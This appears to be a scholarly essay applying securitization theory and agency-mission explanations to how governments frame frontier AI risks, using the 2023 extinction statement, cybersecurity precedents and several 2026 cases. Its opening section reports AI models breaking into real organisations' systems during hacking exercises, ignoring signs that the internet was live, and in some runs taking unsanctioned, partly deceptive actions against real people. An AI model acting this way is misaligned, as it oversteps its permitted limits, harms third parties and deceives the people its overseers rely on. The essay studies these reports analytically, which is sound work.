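# Securitization theory and agency mission as explanations of how AI risks are framed

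## Why the word security matters in AI policy

Political scientists use securitization theory and the study of bureaucratic politics to explain how governments come to treat something as a security problem, and what changes when they do. Scholars developed these approaches by studying subjects such as nuclear crises, migration and the environment, and have since applied both to artificial intelligence. Governments increasingly treat frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, as a matter of national security. In the United States, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes an apparent shift in focus from AI safety, such as building human values into models, to AI security, such as protecting models from cyberattack.

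The same AI model can be treated differently depending on how its risks are labelled. Between June and September 2026, the American company Anthropic examined its own model, Claude Mythos 5, as a faulty product, a British government body tested it as a tool for attackers, and the US government handled it as a strategic asset.

Anthropic investigated four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' computer systems during exercises meant to measure hacking skill. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In September Anthropic concluded that the misconfiguration did not explain everything. The models tended to disregard or misread evidence that they were on the real internet, which the company called biased reasoning, and they would take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task, which it called recklessness.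 Mythos 5 worried the company most. It still attacked when researchers altered the record of its incident to make it plainer that the surroundings were real. The company found no single root cause in the models' training and added new tests for the behaviour, and its account does not attribute the incidents to an enemy.

The AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's body for testing frontier models, wanted to know what an attacker could do with such a model. The institute's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that its testers switched off some of the developers' safety filters and allowed access to the open internet. In April, they had tested an earlier version, Mythos Preview, on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which they estimated would take a person 20 hours. It completed the attack in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. The institute's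 *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* also notes that the simulated network had no active defenders and that the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether it would get into a well-defended system.

The US government wanted to keep Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models out of foreign hands. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent the company a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could have access to them. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, gives the legal grounds as a power to control emerging technologies essential to national security and rules against diversion to foreign military intelligence. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short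 notice, so it shut the models off for everyone. Two weeks later the department exempted "certain trusted partners" from the requirement for Mythos 5, and Anthropic announced that American organisations running critical infrastructure could use it. According to Breaking Defense, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the US government's most sensitive networks, was also using Claude Mythos.

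### Safety and security

People speak of safety when a thing might itself be faulty, as in aviation or engineering, and of security when they fear an attack, as at an airport checkpoint. These examples come from the Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025). Safety is the broader term and covers preventing harm in general. Security involves an adversary who looks for a weak point and, once the defender has fixed it, looks for another.

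Whether a harm is accidental or intentional changes the engineering needed to prevent it. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) ties safety to unintentional failures and security to intentional hostile acts, and illustrates the difference with communication networks. Noise on a line garbles a message at random, and error-correcting codes can repair the damage. Those codes are little help against an opponent who wants to read or forge the message, so the sender needs cryptography. In nuclear policy, the distinction extends to separate institutions. According to *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024), governments negotiated nuclear safety and nuclear security separately, and the two fields developed different laws and practices for sharing information. For example, an accident report is worth publishing, but the location of a gap in a facility's fence should stay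 confidential. The International Atomic Energy Agency has recently suggested that the two communities would benefit from working together more.

Safety and security also differ in who sets the standard. According to *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026), engineers judge safety against the risk that a society will tolerate, and security against a policy that the system's owner writes. The policy divides the system's possible states into authorised and unauthorised ones, and a breach is any entry into an unauthorised state. The paper describes this as an analytical contrast that is messier in practice. The contrast matters for government because a security team can enforce its policy perfectly while the public suffers a harm that the policy's writer left out.

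In AI, the meanings of "safety" and "security" now overlap. Researchers first used "AI safety" mostly for the long-term problem of controlling a possible artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities as broad as a person's. They now also use it for misuse by malicious people, which on the strict definition belongs to security. "Security" has broadened too, and an official who promises AI security may mean any of several things. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which directs how American military and intelligence agencies adopt AI, defines AI security as protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems. When UK AISI tests a model for hacking skill, however, it is trying to protect the people an attacker might use the model against. "National security" is broader still. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*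 (2026), a scheme for scoring American policy proposals, uses that category for export controls and leadership in the global AI race, and has a separate "safety and security" category for testing, incident reporting and human oversight.

The Chinese word *anquan* covers protection from both accidental and deliberate harm, according to a translators' note in *National Standard of the People's Republic of China*, published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Another Chinese document on generative AI has "security" in its original English title, but CSET translated *anquan* as "safety" in most places. The choice between "safety" and "security" in a translated Chinese policy may therefore be the translator's.

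### Four kinds of risk

Most arguments over AI safety and security concern four kinds of risk. Distinguishing them helps because a policy aimed at one can miss or even worsen another.

Misuse is deliberate harm by people who have access to an AI system. The simulated network attack by Mythos Preview is evidence of this risk because it measured how far the model could get when someone directed it at a target. Misuse is also the main focus of CAISI, the US Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples of the "demonstrable risks" the centre concentrates on. The centre began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and now has the longer name in that title. The current name fits a September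 2026 executive order in which President Trump told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that some agencies were still not following the order in December.

Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts outside what the people responsible for it intended. The UK's AI Security Institute found an example in July 2026 while testing models as tools for attackers. It ran a hacking exercise 122 times across seven models, and in ten of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions that the testers counted, and some involved deceiving people, which nobody had told the model to do. The institute found no evidence of resulting real-world harm and conceded that its set-up had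 partly enabled the behaviour, because the filters were off and some tasks were misconfigured so that they looked impossible. But in some runs the agents went out of bounds even though they had what they needed to solve the exercise properly.

Harm to rights and society includes discrimination, surveillance and loss of privacy. When the American and British governments began to frame AI safety mainly as security, experts quoted in Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* (2025) warned that a narrow reading of safety could leave out bias in automated decisions. Here the state may be the source of the danger. NSPM-11 forbids the national security agencies to use AI for censorship or unlawful surveillance. Yet the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, regards the memorandum's assurances about constitutional rights as lip service in *White House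 Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

The fourth risk is loss of advantage to a rival state. NSPM-11 promises "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries" and criticizes earlier administrations for slowing adoption with undue bureaucracy. The feared harm comes from having too little AI or having it too late. Addressing this risk can conflict with addressing the others, because a government worried about China will want to put models into service quickly, while one worried about faults or citizens' rights has reasons to wait.

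The word "security" easily fits misuse and loss of advantage because each involves a human adversary, which loss of control and harm to rights often do not. The Center for AI Policy raised this problem for loss of control when the British government gave UK AISI its present name in February 2025. It argued that looking only at misuse is like worrying about who the pilot is and ignoring whether the aeroplane is sound. The comparison is fair up to a point, but the July tests suggest that people who look closely for misuse may also find faults in the system itself.

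### Framing and the two explanations

The three treatments of Mythos 5 differ in what scholars of political communication call framing. To frame, in Robert Entman's definition, reproduced in Willamette University's *Selection and Salience (Entman)*, is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient". A frame defines a problem, identifies a cause, makes a moral judgement and suggests a remedy. *Shaping the Future of Generative AI for Black Communities* (2026) applied this scheme to public and scholarly writing and sorted the proposed remedies into five groups, which ranged from expanding access to generative AI to resisting it. The choice between these two nearly opposite remedies presumably depends on whether someone sees the problem as exclusion from a useful technology or as the technology itself.

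The dispute over the June licence order was partly about how to frame the risk. According to press reports cited by Mayer Brown, officials acted after a company told them that researchers had found a way round the models' safeguards. That would help American criminals as well as foreign ones, so a rule based on nationality makes sense chiefly if the worry is what other states might gain. Officials were treating the model as an export, whereas Anthropic answered in the language of product safety. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic disagreed that a narrow flaw justified "recalling a commercial model", and said that the weaknesses in the demonstration it had seen were minor, already known, and within reach of other public models. Both frames can be true, because a model can be defective, dangerous in the wrong hands and valuable to a state all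 at once. But the choice of which to stress still decides whether the next step is retraining, better network defences or a licence.

According to securitization theory, an issue becomes a security matter when someone presents it as a threat to the survival of something valued and the relevant audience accepts that claim. Their acceptance can then justify measures that the ordinary rules of politics would not allow.

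The other explanation, the bureaucratic view, is that government action results from bargaining among agencies with different interests and outlooks. Each agency's mission, meaning its staff's shared understanding of their central task, shapes which problems they notice and which remedies they favor.

Securitization theory and agency mission can lead to the same conclusion about a case, but an investigator using the first would study speeches and the reactions to them, while one using the second would study mandates, staff and budgets. One can compare the two explanations by applying the same three questions to each. The first is which risks officials see, and whether they overlook bias or loss of control when discussion turns to adversaries. The second is who gains authority, for instance whether model testing moves from a standards body to an intelligence agency. The third is which exceptional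 measures people accept. The June order may be one such measure, since Mayer Brown judged that a worldwide licence requirement on those legal grounds had no precedent.

Both theories explain how governments treat risks, but neither shows how large the risks are. An audience can accept a trivial threat or dismiss a grave one. An agency whose mission inclines its staff to look for spies may find real ones, and a speaker who gains money or power by raising an alarm may be right. Judging the size of a risk requires other evidence, such as UK AISI's tests, and that evidence is still thin in places. After the July incident, the institute could not say how likely such behaviour would be in other settings or to what extent the model had understood that its targets were real.

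## How an issue becomes a security issue

Ole Wæver, a Danish scholar of international relations, borrowed the word "securitization" from banking in 1989, when security scholars were arguing over whether their field should cover poverty, pollution and migration as well as its traditional subject, war. In *Securitization and Desecuritization*, Wæver (1995) objected that those who wanted to broaden the field assumed that more security was good in itself. People still associate the word "security" with defence and the state, so an activist who calls pollution a security problem may end up handing it to officials who think in terms of threats and enemies.

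### Security as a speech act

Wæver built the theory on an idea from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who noticed that people use some sentences to do things. A bride who says "I do" is getting married, and someone who writes "I give and bequeath my watch to my brother" in a will is giving away a watch. Austin called these utterances performative. They are neither true nor false, but they can fail if the circumstances are wrong, for instance if the bride is already married.

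For Wæver, "security" is a word of this kind. A representative of the state who calls something a security problem "claims a special right to use whatever means are necessary to block it". That claim can fail too. During the Cold War, the communist governments of Eastern Europe regarded almost any contact between their citizens and the West as a danger to the state. These governments had lacked legitimacy since long before their economies did badly in the 1980s, but Wæver thought what was new in 1989 was that the ruling elites themselves lost confidence, and when the final crisis came, nobody was willing to call the country to order.

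In *Security* (1998), the central text of what became known as the Copenhagen School, Wæver, Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde turned this idea into a method for studying cases. Wæver had written in 1995 that something is a security problem "when the elites declare it to be so", but in the 1998 book such a declaration is only a securitizing move, which becomes securitization only if an audience accepts it.

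The full theory has five parts: a securitizing actor, an existential threat, a referent object (what the actor says is in danger), an audience and extraordinary measures. Baele and Thomson's textbook chapter *Securitization Theory* uses the Covid-19 pandemic as an example. In March 2020 Emmanuel Macron told the French that they were "at war", and other leaders used similar language. These leaders were the securitizing actors and their citizens the audience. The referent objects included the nation and the welfare state, and the extraordinary measures included curfews and lockdowns.

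In the 1998 book, the actor can be a lobbyist or pressure group as well as a public official. The referent object can also be something other than a state, as long as people think it has a legitimate claim to survive. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) gives the examples of a national economy, a religious community and a local species of animal. The meaning of survival depends on the object. A state that loses its sovereignty has not survived in this sense, even if all its citizens are alive.

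*Towards a Theory of Securitization* (Stritzel, 2007) lists three conditions from the 1998 book that make a move more likely to succeed. The speaker should follow the usual form of a security claim, which stresses survival and urgency and gives the threat priority over all other issues. The speaker also needs authority with the audience. The third condition concerns the threat itself, because some threats are easier to present as security issues than others. Wæver, for example, doubted that environmental damage fitted the idea of security well, partly because people rarely cause it on purpose, whereas security has traditionally been about one side trying to impose its will on another.

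Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde also place public issues on a scale from non-politicized to politicized to securitized. The state leaves non-politicized issues alone, and nobody debates them in public. Politicized issues are part of ordinary public policy, so governments make decisions and spend money on them. Officials handle securitized issues quickly and in ways that may break normal legal and social rules. Hansen and Nissenbaum (2009), in *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School*, thought the non-politicized category was almost empty, because governments regulate nearly everything to some degree. They suggested calling an issue non-politicized when specialists settle it by consensus and technical rules, with little attention from politicians and journalists. AI safety arguably fit this description until the early 2020s.

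### The extinction statement of 2023

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement. Its signatories said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known researchers in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

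The securitizing actors were the centre and the people who signed. A few signatories, such as the American congressman Ted Lieu, held public office, but most had authority because of their expertise or the companies they ran. In Wæver's 1995 account, a representative of the state performs the act, so these actors could hardly have made a securitizing move. They could under the 1998 account, although they had no power to take extraordinary measures on the public's behalf. The company heads could at least have slowed down their own laboratories.

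The signatories warned of a literally existential threat, but they did not name an enemy or explain how AI would cause extinction. Their wording covers both terrorists who use AI to make a weapon and a system that escapes human control. This makes the statement closer to risk-based securitization, which concerns conditions that could lead to harm, than to threat-based securitization, which concerns a direct danger and often an adversary. The referent object was humanity, so the statement was also an attempt at macrosecuritization, or securitization above the level of the state.

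The audience is harder to identify. In a short introduction, the centre said that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks of AI, and that it wanted to open discussion and show how many experts took those risks seriously. This suggests that the first audience was other researchers, along with journalists and the public. But only governments can make something a global priority, so the signatories needed their acceptance too.

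The extinction statement also did not call for extraordinary measures. Two months earlier, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, had called on laboratories to stop training the most powerful models for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Leaving out such demands probably made the statement easier for people with different views to sign, but it also meant that a government could agree with all of it without doing anything unusual.

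Several governments did accept part of the claim. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the sentence in a speech to the European Parliament. In November, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Yet most of what followed was ordinary politics, such as summits and voluntary testing agreements. Von der Leyen herself proposed an expert panel like the one on climate change. It is also unclear how much of this was due to the statement. In April 2023, a month before the statement came out, the British government had already announced the £100 million taskforce that later became UK AISI.

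The statement was a securitizing move because the signatories presented AI as a threat to survival. It did not become securitization, because no audience with the power to suspend normal rules accepted the risk of extinction as a reason to do so. At most, the statement helped move the issue from the bottom of the scale to the middle, by turning a technical subject into a political one. The American licence order of June 2026 does not change this conclusion, because its referent object was the United States, not humanity.

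### Whose acceptance counts

The audience for the 2023 statement is hard to identify partly because the theory defines audiences so loosely. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde define the audience as the people whom the actor tries to convince, and add little more. Stritzel points out that researchers often cannot tell which audience matters most or when it has been persuaded, and asks what happens if the securitizing actor is a dictator. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde had answered the last question in their 1998 book. As Floyd (2018) notes in *Collective securitisation in the EU*, they thought that acceptance could rest on coercion as well as consent. But counting coerced acceptance makes acceptance harder to recognise, because people may stay silent either out of fear or because they agree.

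Stritzel traces the trouble to a contradiction in the theory. In Wæver's early work, saying "security" is enough to change the situation, which leaves the audience with nothing to do. But if the actor and the audience negotiate over whether something is a threat, the word has no special power, and researchers have to study the people involved and their circumstances. In *Securitization Theory*, Balzacq (2011) calls these the philosophical and sociological versions of the theory and prefers the sociological one. In that version, speakers have to adapt what they say to the audience's feelings and experience, and may use metaphors, images and even silence to persuade it.

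*'Securitization' revisited* (Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, 2016) reviews several later attempts to sort audiences into types. Mark Salter distinguishes popular, elite, technocratic and scientific audiences, each with its own expectations. Sarah Léonard and Christian Kaunert object that Salter does not connect these audiences, which makes it hard to follow how a policy develops. They borrow a model from the political scientist John Kingdon, who argued that policies change when a recognised problem, an available solution and a favourable political mood come together. Different audiences matter to each of these, so an actor might persuade experts that a problem exists but fail to persuade the politicians who would have to act.

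Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka suggest looking for the "enabling audience", the one that gives the actor the power to act. Their example, from a study by Paul Roe, is the British decision to invade Iraq in 2003. The prime minister, Tony Blair, failed to win the public's moral support, but Parliament's formal agreement was enough for the invasion to go ahead.

The idea of an enabling audience makes some AI cases easier to analyse. The Commerce Department did not ask Congress or the public before it sent Anthropic the licence order, because it relied on existing powers. Congress had passed the export-control law years earlier, so one could call it the enabling audience, but it is a stretch to say that it accepted a claim about Mythos 5, a model that did not yet exist.

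### How to tell whether a move has succeeded

Even when researchers know who the audience is, they need a way to tell whether it has accepted the move. The 1998 book says the claim must gain enough "resonance" to make emergency measures possible, but does not explain how to measure this. One proposal, from a study of trafficking in Central Asia, is to look for a change in policy. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka reply that policies change by degrees, so researchers would still have to decide how much change counts as acceptance. A researcher who counted any new policy as acceptance would call the 2023 extinction statement a partial success, while one who looked for broken rules would call it a failure.

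Such disagreements are common in the field. Baele and Thomson report that most authors believe European governments have securitized migration, but others think the attempt was less successful than rival ways of presenting the issue, or that many citizens never accepted it. Baele and Thomson also complain that researchers rarely explain which speeches they chose to study or why. Scholars have tended to pick cases where securitization succeeded, which makes it hard to learn what distinguishes success from failure.

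Wæver has defended the variety of methods as a sign that the theory is productive, but Stritzel argues that scholars cannot improve a theory if they apply it in contradictory ways. Stritzel's worry seems more serious for AI. Almost every government now has some policy on advanced AI, and without a common standard, a researcher looking for securitization could find it in nearly all of them.

### Security without speeches

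Didier Bigo, Jef Huysmans and others, often known as the Paris School, think the Copenhagen School pays too much attention to speeches. They study the daily work of people such as police officers, border guards and intelligence analysts. Croft's *European non traditional security theory* treats their approach as a separate theory of "insecuritization", whereas Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka see it as part of the same debate.

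Bigo describes security professionals as a field, the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's term for a social space whose members share interests and ways of working and compete for influence. These professionals gain authority by convincing others that they know more about threats than outsiders do, and they tend to extend their methods to new subjects. In Europe, for example, they came to deal with migration, asylum, terrorism and drug trafficking together, as parts of what Bigo calls a security continuum. Officials therefore saw these mainly as security problems and paid less attention to causes such as inequality. This could happen without any leader giving a speech about a threat to the nation's survival.

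Tools and laws can have similar effects. Balzacq found that when the European Union connected its databases on internal and external security, some officials came to work as security professionals. Tugba Basaran studied the waiting zones that states create inside airports. Governments often set up these zones through ordinary laws, even though the zones look like exceptional measures. If that is right, researchers cannot follow the Copenhagen School in using broken rules as the test of whether securitization has happened.

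Much of what security agencies do with AI fits the Paris School's description. UK AISI routinely tests models for hacking skill, and the National Security Agency reportedly uses Claude Mythos in its work. Neither required anyone to persuade the public of an existential threat. A researcher who looked only at speeches would find the 2023 statement, which led to few exceptional measures, and might miss the everyday work that is bringing AI companies and security agencies together.

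The weakness of the Paris School's approach is that it becomes hard to say what is not securitization. Baele and Thomson report complaints that the concept now covers everything from speeches and photographs to border fences and databases, and has lost its precision. A defender of the original theory could add that someone usually had to argue for the budget or law behind a routine. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka think the two approaches can be combined, and point out that many researchers already do so. For AI, this would mean studying how UK AISI chooses its tests as well as what ministers say about the results.

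### Real dangers and mere talk

Another objection is that securitization theorists treat real dangers as mere talk. *Meaning of security* describes security as an objective condition that comes in degrees. Its example is the *Titanic*, which could have been safer from icebergs, though never perfectly safe, whatever anyone said about it. On this view, a scholar learns nothing about whether AI might cause human extinction by analysing the wording of the 2023 statement.

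Securitization theorists can accept this because their theory is meant to explain why people treat some dangers as security matters and not others. Wæver never claimed that words alone could stop an army. The size of a danger is often a poor guide to whether people treat it as a security matter. Road accidents kill far more people each year than terrorists do, but governments have suspended civil rights to fight terrorism while accepting road deaths as normal. The same virus reached France and Sweden in 2020, but Swedish leaders appealed to individual responsibility and, unlike French leaders, avoided the language of war.

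Balzacq also sees a political benefit in the theory. If leaders help create a threat by how they define it, citizens can hold them responsible for the definition as well as for responding badly to the threat.

However, a theorist who refuses to judge dangers cannot say when an alarm is false. Buzan had used the word "hypersecuritization" for a tendency to exaggerate threats and respond to them excessively. Hansen and Nissenbaum kept the word but removed exaggeration from its definition, because calling a threat exaggerated implies that there is a real threat to compare it with. Their definition is consistent with the theory, but it does not help a government decide whether to believe a warning like the 2023 statement, which is what the government would most want to know.

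### Cybersecurity as a precedent

Cybersecurity is probably the nearest precedent for AI. Computer scientists dealt with it first, as a technical problem, and governments later made it part of national security. In 1998 Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde described the Pentagon's warnings about hackers as an attempt at securitization that had no effect on other security issues. In 2009 Hansen and Nissenbaum argued that the attempt had succeeded. They cited new institutions, such as the commission on critical infrastructure that President Clinton set up in 1996 and the cyber defence centre that opened in Estonia in 2008 with NATO's support.

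The change began with how people talked about computers. Most computer scientists had tried to write programs that had few serious bugs and were hard for outsiders to break into. In 1991, however, an American advisory board warned that a future terrorist might do more damage "with a keyboard than with a bomb". Hansen and Nissenbaum observe that such warnings are always about more than the network. They become convincing when the speaker connects the network to something people already want to protect, such as the economy or the state. The same is true of AI, since few people would worry about a faulty model for its own sake.

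Hansen and Nissenbaum found three patterns in how people securitize computer networks. The first is hypersecuritization, in which speakers describe a sudden disaster that spreads from one system to the next until it brings down banks, power stations and armed forces. Nothing on this scale had happened, so speakers relied on comparisons such as an "electronic Pearl Harbor", whereas people who warned of nuclear war could point to Hiroshima. The lack of a precedent made the warnings easy to dismiss as exaggerated, but the size of the imagined disaster made them risky to ignore. *Beyond Cyber-Doom* criticises these scenarios as a rhetorical tactic. Unlike Hansen and Nissenbaum, it also assesses how realistic they are, using military history and research on how people behave in disasters.

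Hypersecuritization applies to AI almost unchanged. The signatories of the 2023 statement also lacked a precedent, and they too invoked familiar disasters, in their case pandemics and nuclear war. One difference is that some accounts of AI catastrophe involve a gradual loss of human influence, which would be less sudden than a cyberattack. Another is that people who warn about AI can now point to real incidents, such as the break-ins by Claude models that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, though these did far less harm than the disasters in the warnings.

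The second pattern is everyday security practice, in which speakers use ordinary people's experiences to make a distant disaster believable. Someone who has lost money to online card fraud may find it easier to imagine foreign hackers emptying a bank. Speakers also ask individuals to help protect the network, and treat careless users as a danger because attackers can take over a home computer without its owner noticing. Some FBI officials proposed licensing computer owners in the way drivers are licensed.

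This pattern only partly applies to AI. Many people have encountered a fake voice or a convincing scam message made with AI, so warnings about misuse can draw on their experience. But getting a wrong answer from a chatbot does not obviously make human extinction more believable. Individual users also have less responsibility for the safety of frontier AI than for the safety of their own computers, because a few companies train the models and decide who can use them.

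In Hansen and Nissenbaum's third pattern, technification, speakers present an issue as one that only technical experts can understand, and therefore as politically neutral. This gave computer scientists unusual influence over cybersecurity, because the public and most politicians could not check their claims. Hansen and Nissenbaum warn against confusing technification with desecuritization, which moves an issue back into ordinary politics. When experts take over a security issue, the emergency may seem to be over, but the public still has no say in the issue.

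Technification applies readily to AI, since the 2023 statement got much of its authority from the scientists who signed it. Test results can have a similar effect. When UK AISI reports how often a model completed a simulated attack, the number looks neutral, but someone first had to decide to test hacking skill and not, for example, discrimination. However, AI experts disagree in public more than computer security experts did. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI threatens human survival. Hansen and Nissenbaum found that when environmental scientists argued in public, people began to see some of them as political actors, and this may be happening to AI researchers too.

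Hansen and Nissenbaum tested their ideas on the cyberattacks against Estonia in April and May 2007. After the government moved a Soviet war memorial out of the centre of Tallinn, attackers flooded the websites of the president, Parliament, news media and the two largest banks with traffic until they stopped working. The defence minister called it a national security situation, and *The New York Times* described it as the first real war in cyberspace. But the Estonian government could not convince its NATO allies that this was an armed attack that obliged them to defend it. It could not prove that the Russian state was responsible, and the attackers had not touched the systems that run electricity or traffic. As the *Daily Mail* put it, "in Estonia no one died". NATO sent experts and adopted its first cyber defence policy over the following year.

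Hansen and Nissenbaum call the Estonian case a partial success. The government persuaded the press more easily than its allies, who accepted that there was a threat but not the measure Estonia wanted. The case is a useful comparison for AI, since something similar could happen after a serious AI incident, especially if nobody can establish whether an attacker, a developer or the model itself was to blame.

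### A checklist for AI cases

The following questions can help decide whether an AI case counts as securitization in the Copenhagen School's sense. If only the first two answers are yes, the case is a securitizing move. If all the answers are yes, it is securitization. Anything in between is a partial success, like Estonia's. If nobody has claimed that survival is at stake but security agencies have taken over the work anyway, the Paris School's approach is likely to be more useful.

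1. Did an identifiable person or organisation present AI, or someone's use of it, as a threat to survival? A warning about lost jobs or market share is not enough.
2. Is it clear what the referent object is?
3. Is it clear whose acceptance the actor needed in order to act?
4. Did that audience accept the claim, for example by voting for a measure or complying with it? Press coverage alone does not show this.
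5. Did the actor then break or suspend rules that would normally apply? A law that passes in the usual way is ordinary politics, even if it is strict.
6. Did the measure protect the same referent object as the original claim, and did it depend on that claim? If officials had already planned it, the speech may have made no difference.

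## Talking of threats and talking of risks

Officials often discuss AI as a security matter without naming an enemy or asking anyone to break a rule. Securitization theorists had already disagreed about how to classify this kind of talk in debates about climate change. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde found no emergency measures on the environment, so they judged that attempts to securitize it had failed. Others thought the attempts must have worked, because otherwise governments would not be negotiating over the climate. The dispute led scholars to separate talk of threats from talk of risks.

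### Three ways to describe a danger

In *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, Corry (2012) distinguishes talk of threats from talk of risks by the kind of cause a speaker points to. A speaker who talks of a threat points to a direct cause of harm, while one who talks of a risk points to the conditions that make harm possible and asks for long-term precaution. For example, a minister who wants to contain the wars that drought might start treats climate change as a threat, while one who wants to limit the warming treats it as a risk.

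The example comes from *What's at Stake in Securitising Climate Change?* (von Lucke, Diez and Wellmann, 2013), which draws several other contrasts. A threat is close and puts survival in question, and people can often identify who is behind it, as they could with the Soviet Union. A risk is more distant and diffuse. People can insure themselves against it but cannot get rid of it, so they try to make whatever is at risk more resilient.

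Rhinard, Morsut and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding variation in national climate change adaptation*, used the distinction between talking of threats and talking of risks to study policy in Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) adapted their scheme for AI in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*. The scheme uses three tests to distinguish these two ways of talking from each other and from ordinary politics.

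| Test | Threat-based securitization | Risk-based securitization | Ordinary politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| How does the speaker describe the danger? | Direct harm to the survival of something valued | Conditions that could lead to harm | A problem that people can measure and adjust |
| What action does the speaker call for? | Defence against an outside threat | Better management and more resilience | The best balance with other goods |
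| What does the description justify? | Exceptional measures, such as secrecy or unconstrained action | Precautions, such as safety margins | Trade-offs |

Few real speeches present an issue purely as a threat or purely as a risk. Von Lucke and colleagues describe threat and risk as the two ends of a continuum. *Variations of riskification* (Barquet, Morsut and colleagues, 2024) extends that continuum to include ordinary policymaking, with education policy as the example of the ordinary end.

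### One sentence in three forms

Suppose an official wants to say that AI models could help people make biological weapons. To present this as a threat, the official might say, "Terrorists are using AI to build a virus that could kill millions of us, and we must stop them by any means necessary." To present it as a risk, the official might say, "AI models are getting better at biology while some companies still sell DNA without checking the order, so developers should limit what their models can do and sellers should screen their customers." To present it as a matter of ordinary politics, the official might say, "Limiting what AI models can do in biology would make weapons harder to build but would also slow down vaccine research, and Congress should decide how to weigh security against research."

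An official could believe all three sentences at once. The first has a culprit and a deadline, and a vaccine researcher who complained about losing access to a model would sound like someone getting in the way. The second describes a combination of capable models and careless sellers, with no culprit, and the researcher would be expected to put up with some inconvenience as a precaution. The researcher's work counts as worth protecting in its own right only in the third.

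A speaker who uses the word "risk" may still be talking of a threat. Von Lucke and colleagues give the example of a nuclear terror plot. If officials call it a risk but insist on doing whatever it takes to prevent it, and justify kidnapping or detention without trial on those grounds, they have moved from risk to threat. Nor can a reader identify the form from the measures alone. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that a state worried about its own safety could also order limits on models' biological abilities and tighter screening of DNA orders, which are the precautions in the risk version above.

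### Twenty-five American texts

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells work at the Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks, a research organisation that also supported their study. They wanted to know what leads Americans to talk about AI as a security issue, and what follows when they do. They chose 25 texts from the government, technical experts and the press. To find the government texts, they searched official websites for documents that explicitly discussed AI in connection with national security, technological risks or emerging threats. The expert texts included the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement and "Situational Awareness", a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The press texts came from CNN and *The New York Times*.

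They then labelled passages with 30 codes, each standing for a theme such as regulation. They took the initial codes from securitization theory and added others after a first round of reading. They counted how often each code appeared and how often two codes appeared together, and interpreted the results in light of who had written each text.

The most frequent code was "security", with 1,367 uses, followed by "risk" with 1,135. "Control" had 659, "militarization" 575, "regulation" 457, "protection" 388, "threat" 383, "impact" 293 and "adversary" 255. So these texts dealt with risk about three times as often as threat.

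Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells expected talk of threats to go with adversaries and militarization, and talk of risks to go with regulation. Their codings support the second pairing well. "Regulation" appeared with "risk" 66 times and with "threat" 7 times, or in about 6% of the "risk" codings and 2% of the "threat" codings. "Militarization" appeared at similar rates with both, in about 2% of the "risk" codings and 3% of the "threat" codings. In these texts, "adversary" is a better sign of threat-based talk than "threat" itself, since it appeared 18 times with "militarization" and only once with "regulation".

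The clearest contrast in the study is between two official documents. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, published its *Interim Report* in November 2019. The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) told federal agencies how to make AI safe and trustworthy. "Militarization" made up 10.67% of all codings in the commission's report and 1.60% of those in the order. "Regulation" made up 3.34% of codings in the report and 20.32% in the order. "Risk" made up 42.24% of the codings in the order.

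Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also counted 696 references to China in the commission's report. That seems high for a document whose last appendix starts on page 68, since it would mean about ten a page. They may have used the commission's final report, which is far longer and came out in March 2021. If so, the text they treat as a product of the Trump years appeared under President Biden.

Most of the technical texts named humanity as the thing in danger, though Aschenbrenner's essay was about the United States and its rivalry with China. Two of the 25 texts fitted neither form of securitization. One was Secretary of State Antony Blinken's September 2024 speech on AI and development, which mentioned no enemy and nothing in need of protection.

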